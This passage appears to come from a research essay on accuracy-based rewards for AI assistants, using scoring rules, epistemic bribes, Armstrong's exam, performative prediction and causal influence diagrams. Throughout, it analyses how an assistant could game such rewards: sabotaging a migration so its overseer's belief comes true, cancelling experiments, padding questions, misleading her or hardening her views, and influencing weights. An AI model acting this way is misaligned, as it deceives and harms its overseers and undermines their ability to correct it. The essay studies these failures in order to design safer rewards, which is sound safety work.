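Her loss is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 if she believes the evidence and 1 if she denies the child in plain view. A slight doubt barely reduces her loss, so the bribe mostly rewards outright denial. It works whenever there are more than four children in the summerhouse, because each adds 0.25 to her loss if she believes the evidence.

Konek and Levinstein note that this particular bribe improves overall accuracy only on some measures, though for any measure somebody could construct a bribe that does. Under the logarithmic score, for example, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that Emily gave to what happened, so giving a truth zero probability makes the loss infinite. But she would still do better by almost denying what she sees. With a credence of 0.05 in the child, her loss is about 3.0, plus about 1.2 for the other ten, compared with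 about 6.9 if she believes the evidence.

### Counting the combinations

Joyce and Weatherson object that the case counts only eleven propositions and ignores everything else Emily is committed to. Someone with views about eleven children also has views about combinations, such as "the child in view is there if and only if the first of the others comes out". Emily's credence in this is 0.5 if she follows the evidence, but 0 if she takes the bribe, even though the proposition is then true.

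Eleven yes-or-no questions allow 2,048 possible situations, and each set of situations corresponds to a proposition. After the bribe, Emily is certain of a situation in which the ten children are out and the one in view is not there. In the real situation, all eleven are there. She is completely wrong about every proposition that is true in one of these two situations and false in the other, which is half of all propositions. Her average loss is therefore 0.5, compared with just under 0.25 if she follows the evidence. Joyce and Weatherson prove that no coherent set of credences could do worse than 0.5.

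They don't claim to have ruled out every bribe. Suppose Ankita knows that one event has a 0.9 chance and another a 0.5 chance, and her credences match. Someone offers to make the second event certain if she raises her credence in the first to 0.91. Her total expected loss would fall from 0.34 to about 0.09, and their theorem does not apply, because she would not become certain of anything false.

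Scoring all the combinations would also stop the assistant from padding the list with things the overseer knows. If she treats the backup and the customer records as independent, her average loss over all combinations of the two is about 0.289. Adding 98 facts that she is rightly certain of doesn't change this average, because she gives no credence to any situation where one of them is false.

But the assistant could pad the list with things that nobody knows. Each added fair coin toss halves the effect of her beliefs about the backup and the records on the average, because most of the new combinations also depend on the toss. Telling her the truth about both improves the average by 0.289 when the list has no tosses, but by only about 0.0003 when it has ten.

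### Whether taking the bribe is irrational

Joyce and Weatherson think that accuracy, properly counted, supports the common-sense verdict in Emily's case. Others object to trades even when they increase accuracy. Selim Berker argues that whether a belief leads to true beliefs about other matters does not affect whether it is a good belief. He calls this the separateness of propositions, after the idea in ethics that a benefit to one person does not cancel a harm to another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* compares such trades with killing one healthy patient to give organs to five others. Andow (2023) explores a ban on such trades modelled on Kant's rule against treating humanity merely as a means.

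A complete ban on trading accuracy in one belief for accuracy in another may forbid too much. In another of Joyce and Weatherson's examples, Bojan has a credence of 0.4 that it will rain next week and 0.4 that it will not. Whether or not it rains, his average loss is 0.26, and moving both credences to 0.5 would reduce it to 0.25. This would make one of the two credences less accurate, yet it seems like a good change. Sharadin argues in *Epistemic Consequentialism* that the comparison with separate persons does not support a ban on trades.

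Another explanation of what is wrong with Emily's trade is that some beliefs matter more than others. *Belief downloaders and epistemic bribes* compares her with the philosopher David Christensen's example of a fish enthusiast, who owns a device that replaces one of his beliefs about fish with an expert's. In the post's version, the device also adjusts his related beliefs, so he loses some true ones but gains more. His beliefs don't affect the fish, so he isn't steering anything, and using the device seems reasonable. The post suggests that many truths about fish can make up for one falsehood about fish. But Emily has to believe something that conflicts with what she sees, or believe that her senses are deceiving her, and truths about who comes out to play don't make up for that.

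A designer can also weight the reward by importance. If the proposition about the child in view had a weight above 2.5 and the others had a weight of 1, denial would reduce the reward more than belief would.

The overseer is in a worse position than Emily, who knows what she is trading. When the assistant arranges a trade, as with the sensors, the overseer doesn't know she has given anything up. Even if Konek and Levinstein are right that a belief's effects don't make it rational, the assistant is still rewarded for those effects.

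### Armstrong's exam

Armstrong made two proposals in 2017 that are relevant to which beliefs should count. One is the exam mentioned earlier, from *True understanding comes from passing exams*, which involves a human and two AIs, here called the tutor and the invigilator.

1. Both AIs start with the same probabilities, called P. The designers assemble a very large number of yes-or-no questions that are close to 50–50 according to P.
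2. The tutor receives new evidence, updates its probabilities and talks with the human, trying to get her to understand what it now knows.
3. A random draw selects one question. The invigilator, which still knows only P, rewrites the question in terms she is likely to understand.
4. She answers, and both AIs earn a reward if she is right.

Each feature of the exam, including the paired negations and the occasional, unannounced timing described earlier, closes off a way of passing without understanding:

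| Feature | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| A random question from an enormous list | Drilling her on a few answers, or talking only about easy questions |
| Questions close to 50–50 under P | Padding the list with facts that were obvious from the start |
| Every question paired with its negation | Telling her always to answer "no" |
| An invigilator that knows only P | Giving away the answer in the wording |
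| No conversation between her and the invigilator | Learning the answer from her and handing it back |
| A surprise exam | Teaching her properly only when an exam is due |

If the list has a million questions and a student memorises the answers to 100 of them and guesses the rest, her chance of passing rises from 50% to only 50.005%. The tutor also gains nothing by keeping a hard question from coming up, since it is on the list whether or not the student has thought about it.

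One commenter doubted that this requires understanding. The AI might find a form of the questions that is easy to memorise, and give her what amounts to a compressed table of answers. The reply was that she would have to use the table in her head, and understanding helps people do that. This seems right for a subject with some structure, such as how a disease spreads. It is less convincing for a list of unrelated facts, where there may be nothing more to understand.

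Another commenter raised a more damaging objection, that random questions may miss what matters. New evidence changes the probabilities of a vast number of things, most of which don't matter to people, so someone could do well on the exam without knowing about the most important change. Suppose ten of the million questions concern whether humanity survives. If the tutor leaves her wrong about all ten, her chance of passing falls by one in 100,000. The post's author agreed that this was a problem and said he was thinking about it.

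A commenter in the same thread suggested a third AI that writes the questions. It would be rewarded for questions that the invigilator considers 50–50, that the tutor can answer and that the human gets wrong. Such an AI would search for whatever the tutor had failed to explain, including convenient omissions. But it would be rewarded for hard questions whether or not they were important, so a question about an obscure point of chemistry could earn as much as one about the end of humanity. The commenter also thought the reward was probably not quite right, because the questions should be hard but not impossible.

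The exam also doesn't prevent the tutor from trading accuracy on some questions for accuracy on others. If one false belief leads the human to answer ten questions correctly and one incorrectly, the tutor's expected reward goes up.

### The test for important facts

Armstrong returned to the problem in his June post, which contrasts air pressure in Antarctica with the presence of free humans. He assumes that the designers already have a measure of how well a human understands the world. They can then define a statement as accuracy-increasing if hearing it would improve her understanding. He proposes that she understands the important facts about a world if no short accuracy-increasing statement would radically change how good she thinks that world is.

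Suppose an AI describes a pleasant future but leaves out that everyone in it is under the influence of brain slugs. One short sentence about the slugs would change the listener's mind, so she has not yet understood the important facts. Under this test, nobody has to list brain slugs beforehand for them to count. Air pressure in Antarctica doesn't count, because learning it would hardly change anyone's opinion of the future.

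Armstrong saw that a true statement can also present things in the worst possible light. His revised test therefore allows such statements, provided that further accuracy-increasing statements would undo their effect on the listener. In his example, the brain slugs turn out to be a popular kind of hat in which people store backup memories. The listener was therefore right to like the future, and she passes the test even if nobody tells her what the slugs are.

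The revision makes the test too easy to pass, because it requires only that a reassuring truth exist, and for many grave facts there is one that would calm some listeners. There is also no stated reason to stop the exchange after the second statement. A third might alarm her again, and a fourth might reassure her. A stricter version would use her assessment after she has heard everything relevant, but that would give up the restriction to short statements.

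That restriction causes difficulties. Brain slugs are easy to explain in a sentence, but a flaw in a complicated plan might take fifty pages to explain, so no short statement would reveal it. Or the plan might have twenty small problems, each of which would lower her opinion of it slightly. No single one would change her opinion radically, so she passes, though she would reject the plan if she knew about them all.

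The test also has the flaws of the measure of understanding it uses. If that measure treats all propositions alike, a falsehood about something important counts as increasing accuracy when it comes with enough trivial truths. A crucial truth can also fail to count, as with the earlier report that three of the last four migrations had failed, which was true but made the overseer's belief about tonight less accurate. If someone would overreact to a fact in this way, an AI can omit it and still pass the test, however important the fact is.

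Finally, an overseer whose opinion never changes passes the test automatically. If she has decided that tonight's migration is a good idea and will not listen to objections, no statement, however long, would change her assessment. An assistant rewarded when she passes could therefore earn the reward by making her stubborn instead of explaining the plan to her.

### Weighting by interest

Philosophers call a version of Armstrong's difficulty the problem of trivial truths. If true belief is valuable in itself, it is hard to explain why people are indifferent to so many truths. Grimm (2008), in *Epistemic Goals and Epistemic Values*, asks whether someone who declines to spend an evening memorising the Topeka, Kansas, phone book has really missed an opportunity.

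In his work on the value of true belief, Alvin Goldman counts accurate beliefs only when they answer questions that interest the person. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he uses this standard to compare social practices, such as systems of law, by how much accuracy they produce on average. An accuracy reward based on this standard would weight each proposition by the overseer's interest in it. If she cares about the backup and the customer records but not at all about the office equipment, the 98 facts about the equipment get no weight and the weighted average stays at 0.49.

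But people are not interested in things they have never heard of, so the software flaw would have no weight until someone told her about it. Interests also change, and an assistant that writes her daily report is well placed to change them. If it makes her as interested in ten easy questions as she is in the two hard ones, the average falls from 0.49 to 0.98/12, or about 0.08. The designer could use the interests she would have if she were better informed, but working out what those are is close to the problem Armstrong's test was meant to solve.

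### Weighting by the value of information

The designer could instead weight each proposition by how much knowing the answer would improve the overseer's decisions. Decision theorists call this the value of information. It is the expected value of her decision if she learns the answer first, minus the expected value if she decides without it. A phone number in Topeka would have no value to her unless she might call it. I. J. Good showed in 1967 that the value of information is never negative for someone who maximises expected value, provided the information is free.

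In the migration example, suppose that a successful migration is worth 1 to her, a failed one is worth −1, and cancelling is worth 0. Her credence in failure is 0.8, so she cancels. If she could learn the result in advance, she would go ahead only if the migration was going to work, which she thinks has a probability of 0.2. The information is therefore worth 0.2 by her estimate. The assistant knows that the migration has a 0.9 chance of working, so by its estimate the information is worth 0.9.

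The difference matters a great deal. If her own credences set the weight, the assistant gains by making her more confidently wrong:

| Her credence in failure | Expected loss | Weight by her own lights | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (as things stand) | 0.58 | 0.2 | 0.116 |
| 0.1 (the assistant informs her) | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 (the assistant misleads her) | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.009 |

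The assistant earns about the same reward for misleading the overseer as for informing her (very slightly more, before rounding). She sees little point in finding out more about things she is nearly certain of, so her worst errors, the confident ones, get the smallest weights. Using the assistant's probabilities to set the weights avoids this, but gives the assistant some influence over how much her errors count.

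Either way, the weight depends on her having a decision to make. If the assistant could start the migration before she had a chance to cancel it, nothing she learned afterwards would help her decide whether to go ahead, so the weight would fall to zero, and so would the penalty for leaving her misinformed. For the same reason, the decisions that set the weights have to include whether to shut the assistant down, because otherwise the truth about its conduct might have no weight.

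Weighting beliefs entirely by their effect on decisions also has drawbacks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some experiments seem worth doing even if no decision depends on the result. An overseer may reasonably want to know why last month's migration failed, even if she can't undo it and plans no others. And the more closely the weights measure how useful her beliefs are for the task, the more the accuracy reward duplicates the task reward, which gives her true beliefs no value of their own.

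### Who sets the weights

The assistant has an incentive to influence the weights whenever the overseer is wrong about something. If it gets the weight on the backup reduced from 1 to 0.1, it reduces its loss by 0.9 × 0.49 = 0.441 without telling her anything. If the designers set the weights before the assistant starts work, it can't influence them, but the weights will omit whatever the designers didn't foresee. The overseer could set them as she goes along, but much of what she knows about the work comes from the assistant's reports. A program could infer them from how she spends her time, but the assistant's reports affect that too.

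A safer approach would combine fixed weights for a few matters that are always important, such as security and whether the assistant is following instructions, with questions chosen by auditors who do not rely on the assistant. The auditors would need their own access to the systems, because otherwise they would only ask about things the assistant had chosen to reveal.

Auditors who ask only about whatever turned out to matter will reward false alarms. Suppose they ask what the overseer believed about the software flaw only if attackers exploit it. This rightly penalises an assistant that kept quiet about the flaw. But because the question comes up only after an attack, a credence of 1 scores best, even though the chance of an attack was 0.3. The assistant therefore does best to convince her that every possible disaster is certain. To avoid this, the auditors have to choose their questions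 by a rule that doesn't depend on the answers, and ask about the flaws that nobody exploited as well.

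## Whether a different scoring rule removes the incentive

The thresholds for steering and simplifying all came from the Brier loss, but the assistant would have a reason to change events under any score that depends only on the overseer's credence and the outcome. A short piece of algebra shows this.

Let S(b, 1) be the score if the proposition turns out true and S(b, 0) the score if it turns out false, with higher scores better. The expected score is

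pS(b, 1) + (1 − p)S(b, 0) = S(b, 0) + p[S(b, 1) − S(b, 0)]

For a fixed credence b, the expected score is a straight line in the chance p, with slope S(b, 1) − S(b, 0). The assistant is indifferent to p only if this slope is zero. To make it indifferent whatever the overseer believes, S(b, 1) has to equal S(b, 0) at every credence. But then she gets the same score whether she is right or wrong, so the score could reward her for being confident but not for being accurate.

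Under a strictly proper score, the true chance is the only best credence. Such a score leaves the assistant indifferent to whether a proposition is true at one credence at most. As the overseer's credence rises, the score for a true proposition rises and the score for a false one falls, so the two can be equal only once. Under both the Brier and logarithmic losses, they are equal at 0.5. If the overseer's credence that the migration will fail is 0.8, the logarithmic loss is about 0.22 if it fails and 1.61 if it succeeds, so an assistant whose overseer ignores its reports still gains by making the migration fail.

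### Paying for the better outcome

A designer can shift the point of indifference by adding a term to the score that depends only on the outcome. The score stays proper because the overseer's beliefs don't affect the added term. For "tonight's migration will fail", the loss could be (b − x)² + x, where x is 1 if the migration fails and 0 otherwise. The slope of the expected loss in p rises from 1 − 2b to 2 − 2b, which is never negative, so making failure more likely never raises the assistant's reward. When the overseer won't listen, normal work now has an expected loss of 0.68 and silent sabotage has a loss of 1.04.

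Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) studied this problem in prediction markets, where people trade on what will happen. For example, a company's internal market on whether a product will launch successfully may give an employee a reason to sabotage the launch. They call a mechanism "principal-aligned" if it never encourages actions that harm the person running it, and they characterise every proper scoring rule with this property. With n forecasters, an aligned mechanism must in the worst case pay out on the order of n times as much as an ordinary one. The larger payout matters less for an AI, because its reward is only a number.

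For the migration, the extra term has the same effect as raising the task penalty for failure by λ, which the designer could have done without referring to accuracy. Adding the term also requires the designer to know, for every proposition on the list, which outcome is better. If the proposition is "tonight's security scan will report a problem", a penalty for reported problems gives the assistant another reason to narrow the scan.

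The payment can also strengthen the incentive to simplify. With the ten experiments, a penalty of λ for each one that doesn't succeed stops the assistant from cancelling them, but the safe repeats always succeed and so avoid the penalty. Running the real experiments now earns 5 − 7.5λ and replacing them with repeats earns 1, so replacing them earns more once λ exceeds about 0.53, down from 1.6 without the payment.

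The other repairs escape the opening argument by bringing in a further number, such as the chance itself or what the overseer believed earlier.

### Subtracting the event's own uncertainty

Simplifying increases the assistant's reward because the expected Brier loss includes p(1 − p). If the designer subtracts this term, only the belief gap, (b − p)², remains. An overseer who knows the chance then has a loss of zero whether the chance is 0.5 or 1. The assistant gains nothing by cancelling experiments, and announced sabotage of the migration doesn't increase its reward at any λ.

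Steering survives in a different form. The gap is zero whenever p equals b, so the assistant does best on accuracy by moving the chance to her credence and stopping there. In the migration example, with an overseer who won't listen, its expected total reward is

(1 − p) − λ(0.8 − p)²

The assistant's expected reward is highest when the chance of failure is p = 0.8 − 1/(2λ), as long as that is above 0.1, the lowest chance it can achieve. The assistant therefore starts steering once λ exceeds about 0.71, compared with 1.67 under the Brier loss. It raises the chance of failure from 0.1 to 0.3 at λ = 1 and to 0.7 at λ = 5, so the sabotage is partial.

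The adjusted score can also give the assistant a reason to make the migration less reliable even when the overseer expects it to succeed. For example, this happens if her credence in failure is 0.3, the chance of failure is 0.1, and λ exceeds 2.5.

Someone also has to find out p, since the designer sees only whether the migration failed. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give an estimate that is right on average. If n similar events all have credence b, and a fraction p̂ of them happen, the estimate of the belief gap is

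(p̂ − b)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)

The second part corrects for luck in a small sample. With ten migrations, two failures and a credence of 0.8 in failure, the estimate is 0.36 − 0.018, or about 0.34. The method needs at least two events, so it can't score a migration that happens only once unless the designer treats other migrations as equivalent to it.

Grouping events discards information. In the earlier example, the overseer gives every software build a 0.3 chance of failing, and 30% of them do fail. If the designer scores all the builds as one group, she has no belief gap, so the assistant gets no reward for telling her which builds are risky. Scoring routine and risky builds separately gives her an average gap of 0.12, so the assistant again has a reason to inform her. But the assistant may be the only one who can tell the two kinds apart, and sorting the builds would let it influence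 the score.

### Scoring her against what the assistant believes

The designer could instead score the overseer's credences against the assistant's own, as assistive state estimation does with the KL divergence. The designer then does not need to estimate the chance from repeated events, but the divergence is zero whenever the two sets of credences match, even if both are uninformed.

Suppose the overseer and the assistant both have a credence of 0.5 that a new backup tool will work tonight. A test would show the assistant that the chance is really either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability. If it runs the test and she accepts the result, the divergence between their credences is zero, as it was before, so the assistant gains nothing in return for any resources the test uses. If she moves only halfway, to 0.7 or 0.3, the divergence rises to about 0.12, and the assistant would have done better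 not to run the test. Under the Brier loss, moving halfway lowers her expected loss from 0.25 to 0.13, so the assistant has a reason to run the test even if she doesn't fully accept the result.

The designer can restore the reward for learning by adding a penalty for the assistant's own uncertainty, measured by the entropy of its credences. This turns the score back into the ordinary logarithmic loss, because

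expected logarithmic loss = KL divergence + entropy of the assistant's credences

The assistant can reduce its uncertainty about tonight's backup either by testing the tool or by deciding to disable it. The term that rewards investigation therefore also rewards making the outcome easier to predict. Subtracting p(1 − p) has the same side effect if p is the assistant's own estimate.

The incentive to steer also remains, because the assistant can still bring the divergence to zero by changing the chance to match the overseer's credence. If the score relies on the credences the assistant reports, the assistant can do this without changing the chance, by reporting the overseer's credences as its own.

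### Scoring improvement

Another possibility is to reward the assistant for how much more accurate she becomes. Let b₀ be her credence before the assistant starts work and b her credence afterwards. The reward is the fall in her Brier loss, (b₀ − x)² − (b − x)², and its expected value is

(b₀ − p)² − (b − p)²

At best, the overseer ends up with b = p, and the assistant earns (b₀ − p)². In the original migration example, this is 0.49, all of it for informing her.

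This score does remove silent steering. If she ignores the assistant, b equals b₀ and the reward is zero whatever happens to the migration. But the assistant can now earn a reward by creating a surprise and then explaining it. Suppose the overseer correctly believes at the start that the chance of failure is 0.1:

| What the assistant does | Expected task reward | Expected improvement | Expected total reward |
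|---|---|---|---|
| Works normally | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Sabotages the migration and tells her it will fail | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81λ |

The assistant gains from sabotage once λ exceeds about 1.11, whereas announced sabotage under the Brier loss required a λ above 10. The threshold is also lower for more reliable systems, falling to about 1.01 if the chance of failure is 0.01. The assistant can exploit the largest surprise when a well-informed overseer has a dependable system, even though that overseer should be the safest.

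The overseer starts with a credence of 0.5 in each of the ten experiments, so running them as planned does not improve her accuracy, while cancelling one and telling her improves it by 0.25. The assistant still cancels when λ exceeds 2, the same threshold as under the Brier loss, so changing the scoring rule does not protect the experiments.

A mistaken warning also gives the assistant a reason to make the warning come true. Suppose the assistant wrongly reports a fault, which raises her credence in failure from 0.1 to 0.3. The expected improvement is now 0.4p − 0.08. If the migration still has a 0.1 chance of failing, the assistant expects to lose 0.04λ, but if it makes the migration fail, it gains 0.32λ.

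The timing of b₀ also matters, because an assistant that can mislead the overseer before the designer records b₀ can later collect a reward for correcting her. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, study a related worry, that an informant will delay news. They call a measure of information valid if it equals the value of the news for some decision, and they prove that valid measures are the only ones that never give an informant a reason to withhold news. The quantity (b₀ − p)² is valid because it is the average amount by which the news would reduce the overseer's loss on a bet scored by the Brier loss. Their result concerns when an informant reveals news, so it offers no protection against an informant that can cause the events it reports.

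### Forecasters who influence what they forecast

Researchers working on proper scores assumed from early on that forecasters cannot influence the events they predict. Boeken and colleagues trace an explicit statement of this assumption to McCarthy in 1956, who also assumed that the person paying for the forecast cannot influence the event. More recent work drops the assumption and studies performative predictions, which affect what they predict. For example, a forecast of high inflation may lead people to buy early and so push prices up.

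*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models an expert who reports a probability r for an event whose original probability is p. In one version, the report moves the probability toward r, to αr + (1 − α)p, where α measures the expert's influence. In another, an extreme report moves the probability toward one half, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay home. The expert also faces an audit whose expected penalty grows with the gap between r and p.

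Chan proves that in both versions, under any strictly proper score, reporting p is optimal only if p is 0, 0.5 or 1. No audit penalty is large enough to change this, though a larger one brings the best report closer to p. Suppose p is 0.7 and α is 0.2 in the first version. Under the Brier loss without audits, the expert does best to report about 0.77, which raises the chance to about 0.71. With an expected audit penalty of twice the squared gap between the report and p, the best report is about 0.715.

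A constant score combined with the audit does work in Chan's model. Chan compares this to a salary with a penalty for misreporting. The opening argument permits a constant score, but such a score doesn't reward accuracy, so the whole incentive to be honest comes from the audit. But an auditor needs some independent knowledge of p, and Chan says it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm. Applied to the overseer, the audit would compare her credence with the chance before the assistant interfered, which already prevents the assistant's influence on the world from affecting its reward.

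In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) let the expert's report affect the chance of the event in any way, described by a function f. A report r is honest if it is a fixed point, f(r) = r, which means it is accurate once its own effects are included. They show that for every strictly proper score, there are cases where only one report is honest and the expert does better with a dishonest one. Under fairly mild assumptions about how f arises, the highest-scoring report is almost never honest unless it is extreme.

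The size of the error depends on how much influence the expert has. For a yes-or-no event scored by the Brier loss, their bound implies that if changing the report by 0.1 can change the event's probability by at most 0.02, the best report is off by at most 0.1. In their simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly generated influence, the average distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10.

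For yes-or-no events, they show that if the designer knows a limit on the expert's influence, some proper score keeps the error as small as the designer likes. Their construction makes the stakes grow exponentially with the reported probability, so an expert might have millions of dollars at stake near a probability of two thirds and a few cents near one half. They also prove that every score with such a tight bound on the error has stakes that vary exponentially. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small, even when the expert's influence is limited.

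Requiring honesty also doesn't determine which self-fulfilling forecast the expert picks. In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability of a run on a bank, and readers withdraw money partly because of the forecast. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each turn out to be accurate. Their expected losses under the Brier loss are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so an AI restricted to honest forecasts is indifferent between 0.1, where the bank is probably safe, and 0.9, where it is probably ruined, and prefers either to 0.6.

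### Conditional forecasts

Sometimes no single forecast can be honest, because giving it changes the probability of the event. *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2026) gives an example in which officials intervene to prevent an event if its forecast probability is above 0.5. The event's probability is 0.25 if they intervene and 0.8 if they don't. A forecast of 0.8 is wrong because it triggers the intervention, and a forecast of 0.25 is wrong because it doesn't. The forecaster can avoid this by giving two conditional forecasts, 0.25 if officials intervene and 0.8 if they don't.

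A conditional forecast gives a probability for the outcome under each possible condition. It is correct if each probability matches the outcome's chance under that condition after the forecast is made. The outcome is "forecast-invariant" if the forecast doesn't affect its chance within any condition. In the 2025 paper, Boeken and colleagues prove that if the designer knows only which variables can affect which, correct conditional forecasts are guaranteed to exist exactly when the conditions account for every way the forecast could affect the outcome. If the forecast also frightened the public into staying at home, conditioning on the officials' decision alone would not be enough.

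Even when correct forecasts exist, proper scores may not encourage them. Suppose a client picks whichever of two projects has the higher forecast probability of success. The true probabilities are 0.5 and 0.25. Honest forecasts lead her to pick the first project, with an expected Brier loss of 0.25. If the forecaster instead forecasts only 0.2 for the first, she picks the second, and the expected loss falls to about 0.19. Nobody tests the false forecast, because the first project never goes ahead.

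Their main theorem is that this failure is general. If a slightly wrong forecast of an easy event scores better than a perfect forecast of a hard one, no score of the usual kind guarantees a correct forecast, even for the condition that actually occurs. Under the Brier loss, for example, a forecast of 0.4 for an event with a chance of 0.25 has an expected loss of 0.21, which is less than the 0.25 for a perfect forecast of a coin toss. The proof assumes forecast-invariance and a discrete set of conditions, and it allows the forecast to influence which condition occurs in any way. If people always responded to forecasts in one known way, a suitable score might still exist.

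Boeken and colleagues offer two remedies. The first scores the forecaster by the estimated belief gap described earlier. The second assumes that a decision maker picks the action that looks best given the forecasts, and scores the forecaster by the payoff the decision maker receives. They add a small accuracy score to that payoff, with a weight below the smallest difference in expected payoff between any two actions. The accuracy score is then too small to change which action is best for the forecaster, but it still rewards a correct forecast for that action. Oesterheld and Conitzer study the setting of the second remedy in *Decision Scoring Rules*, where a principal follows an expert's recommendation and then pays the expert according to the prediction and the outcome.

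### When someone else holds the belief

In most of these models, a forecaster's own report moves the outcome. The migration assistant moves the outcome directly, and the overseer holds the belief. This makes the positive results much less applicable to the assistant. A limit on how far a report can move the chance of an outcome does not cover an assistant that can raise the chance of failure to 1 by acting directly while the overseer's credence stays at 0.8.

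The exponential score from Oesterheld and colleagues is higher when the named event happens than when it doesn't, at every credence. Applied to the overseer's beliefs, it would always reward the assistant for bringing about that event. The assistant would then have a reason to make the migration succeed if the named event is success, and to wreck it if the named event is failure.

*Predicting Own Action* (Oka, Todo and colleagues, 2014) comes closer to the assistant's position because its forecaster controls the event. The paper considers crowdsourcing projects in which workers predict their own future actions. With a strictly proper score, a worker's best prediction is self-fulfilling, meaning that her behaviour will match it if she then acts in her own interest. The project gets a prediction it can rely on, and steering is the purpose of the scheme. But the worker chooses both the prediction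 and the action, whereas an overseer who expects failure hasn't asked the assistant to bring it about.

Scoring conditional beliefs doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the designer scores the overseer's credence in failure given the action the assistant actually takes. She gives a credence of 0.8 to failure under normal work, though the true chance is 0.1, and is certain that deleting the database would cause failure. Normal work then has an expected loss of 0.58, and deletion has a loss of zero. The assistant has a reason to delete the database because she understands the consequences of that action better. The incentive to steer the world has become an incentive to select which belief is scored, which the assistant does by choosing its action. The designer could score both beliefs if the assistant sometimes acted at random, but then it would sometimes have to delete the database.

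Competition between forecasters has a similar weakness. Hudson shows in *Joint Scoring Rules* that a zero-sum contest between agents who make predictions for a decision maker removes their incentive to influence her choice. With two agents and the Brier loss, each would earn its rival's loss minus its own, so the event's own uncertainty cancels out. Two assistants that each inform a different overseer could compete in the same way. But an assistant that can act on the servers could sabotage the migration and tell only its own overseer. If the other overseer still had a credence of 0.1 in failure, the assistant that sabotaged the migration would earn 0.81.

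Giving accuracy a small weight, λ, is the remedy that carries over best, because the assistant's reward is already a task payoff plus a weighted accuracy score. If λ is small enough, accuracy only breaks ties between actions that are equally good for the task. In the migration example, any λ below 1 prevents the assistant from steering toward failure, whatever the overseer believes. But λ had to be below about 0.03 to stop the assistant from dragging out a deployment, and above 0.26 to get it to show the full manual page. If the payoffs are in the same units, no single λ does both.

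The table compares the scores on the three loopholes.

| Score | Steering | Simplifying | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier loss | Rewards pushing the event to certainty on the side she leans toward | Rewards making events certain | Rewards dropping beliefs with large losses |
| Constant score, set at zero | No incentive | No incentive | No incentive, but no reason to inform her either |
| Brier loss plus a penalty for the worse outcome | Rewards steering only toward the outcome the designer prefers | Rewards safe successes, even nearly worthless ones | Also rewards dropping events likely to turn out badly |
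| Belief gap, (b − p)² | Rewards moving the chance to her exact credence | No incentive if she knows the chance | Rewards dropping wrong beliefs and grouping events so that errors cancel |
| KL divergence from the assistant's credences | Rewards moving the chance to her exact credence | No incentive if she accepts what the assistant knows | Rewards dropping disagreements and leaving questions uninvestigated |
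| Improvement over her earlier credence | No incentive if her credence stays the same; otherwise rewards making the assistant's own reports come true | Rewards settling events in a surprising way and explaining them | Rewards adding trivial questions that she starts out wrong about |

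## Separating the assistant's influence on events from its reward for accuracy

A designer can also keep the Brier loss and limit how the assistant can affect it. If the assistant cannot influence the outcome being scored, it can lower the expected loss on a proposition only by moving the overseer's credence toward the proposition's chance of being true. The designer therefore has to find every way the assistant's choices can affect its accuracy reward and block those that work by changing events.

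### Causal influence diagrams

Researchers map such routes with causal influence diagrams. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) used them in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* to find out which variables an agent could have an incentive to observe or control. A diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly affects another, and the arrows never form a loop. One node is the agent's decision, another is its reward (called its utility), and the rest describe the world.

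Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, prove a simple rule for reading these diagrams. An agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a directed path, which follows the arrows forward, runs from its decision through that variable to its reward. If there is such a path, the incentive exists for at least some choice of numbers in the diagram.

The paper's example is a recommender that earns a reward for clicks. The posts it shows affect the user's opinions, which affect her clicks and therefore the reward. The recommender might provoke strong emotions because an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict. The paper proposes rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The posts may still change her opinions, but those changes no longer affect the reward.

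The rule uses only the arrows, so it cannot show how strong an incentive is. It also leaves out side effects, such as a change in opinion that the recommender causes but gains nothing from. And it depends on the diagram being correct, since a missing arrow can hide an incentive.

### The diagram for an accuracy reward

In the migration example, the assistant's decision covers both what it does on the servers and what it tells the overseer. The accuracy reward depends on her credence and on the outcome, and the assistant can affect each of them:

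action → message → credence → accuracy reward

action → state of the servers → outcome → accuracy reward

The assistant can raise its accuracy reward by informing the overseer in its message, or by steering or simplifying what happens on the servers. A repair has to keep the reward for informing while preventing the assistant from earning accuracy reward through its effects on the servers. The task reward still has to depend on the outcome, because otherwise the assistant would have no reason to do the migration well.

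A complete diagram has more arrows than these. What happens on the servers affects what the overseer sees, and so what she believes. What she believes affects what she does, and her actions affect the servers. The message path therefore has a branch that runs through events:

action → message → credence → her decision → outcome → accuracy reward

### Scoring only what is already settled

The simplest fix is to score only beliefs about facts that were settled before the assistant acted, such as whether this afternoon's trial run succeeded. The assistant can't affect its reward by changing these facts, because they are already in the past. Assistive state estimation had this protection because it scored the user's beliefs about the present state.

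The designer also has to protect the record of each fact, because an assistant that can edit the log of the trial run can make a false belief count as true. And the fact has to be settled before any action the reward might influence. Suppose someone asks the overseer each morning, before she reads the report, whether the previous night's migration failed. The outcome is settled by then, but the assistant could still affect it while it was working. An assistant that plans ahead would have the same reason for sabotage as before.

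The main drawback is that the reward doesn't cover the overseer's beliefs about the future, which she needs when she decides whether to shut the assistant down. She may know the result of every trial run and still assign a probability of 0.8 to tonight's migration failing. Her loss on the settled facts is already zero, so the assistant gets no reward for explaining why those results make failure unlikely.

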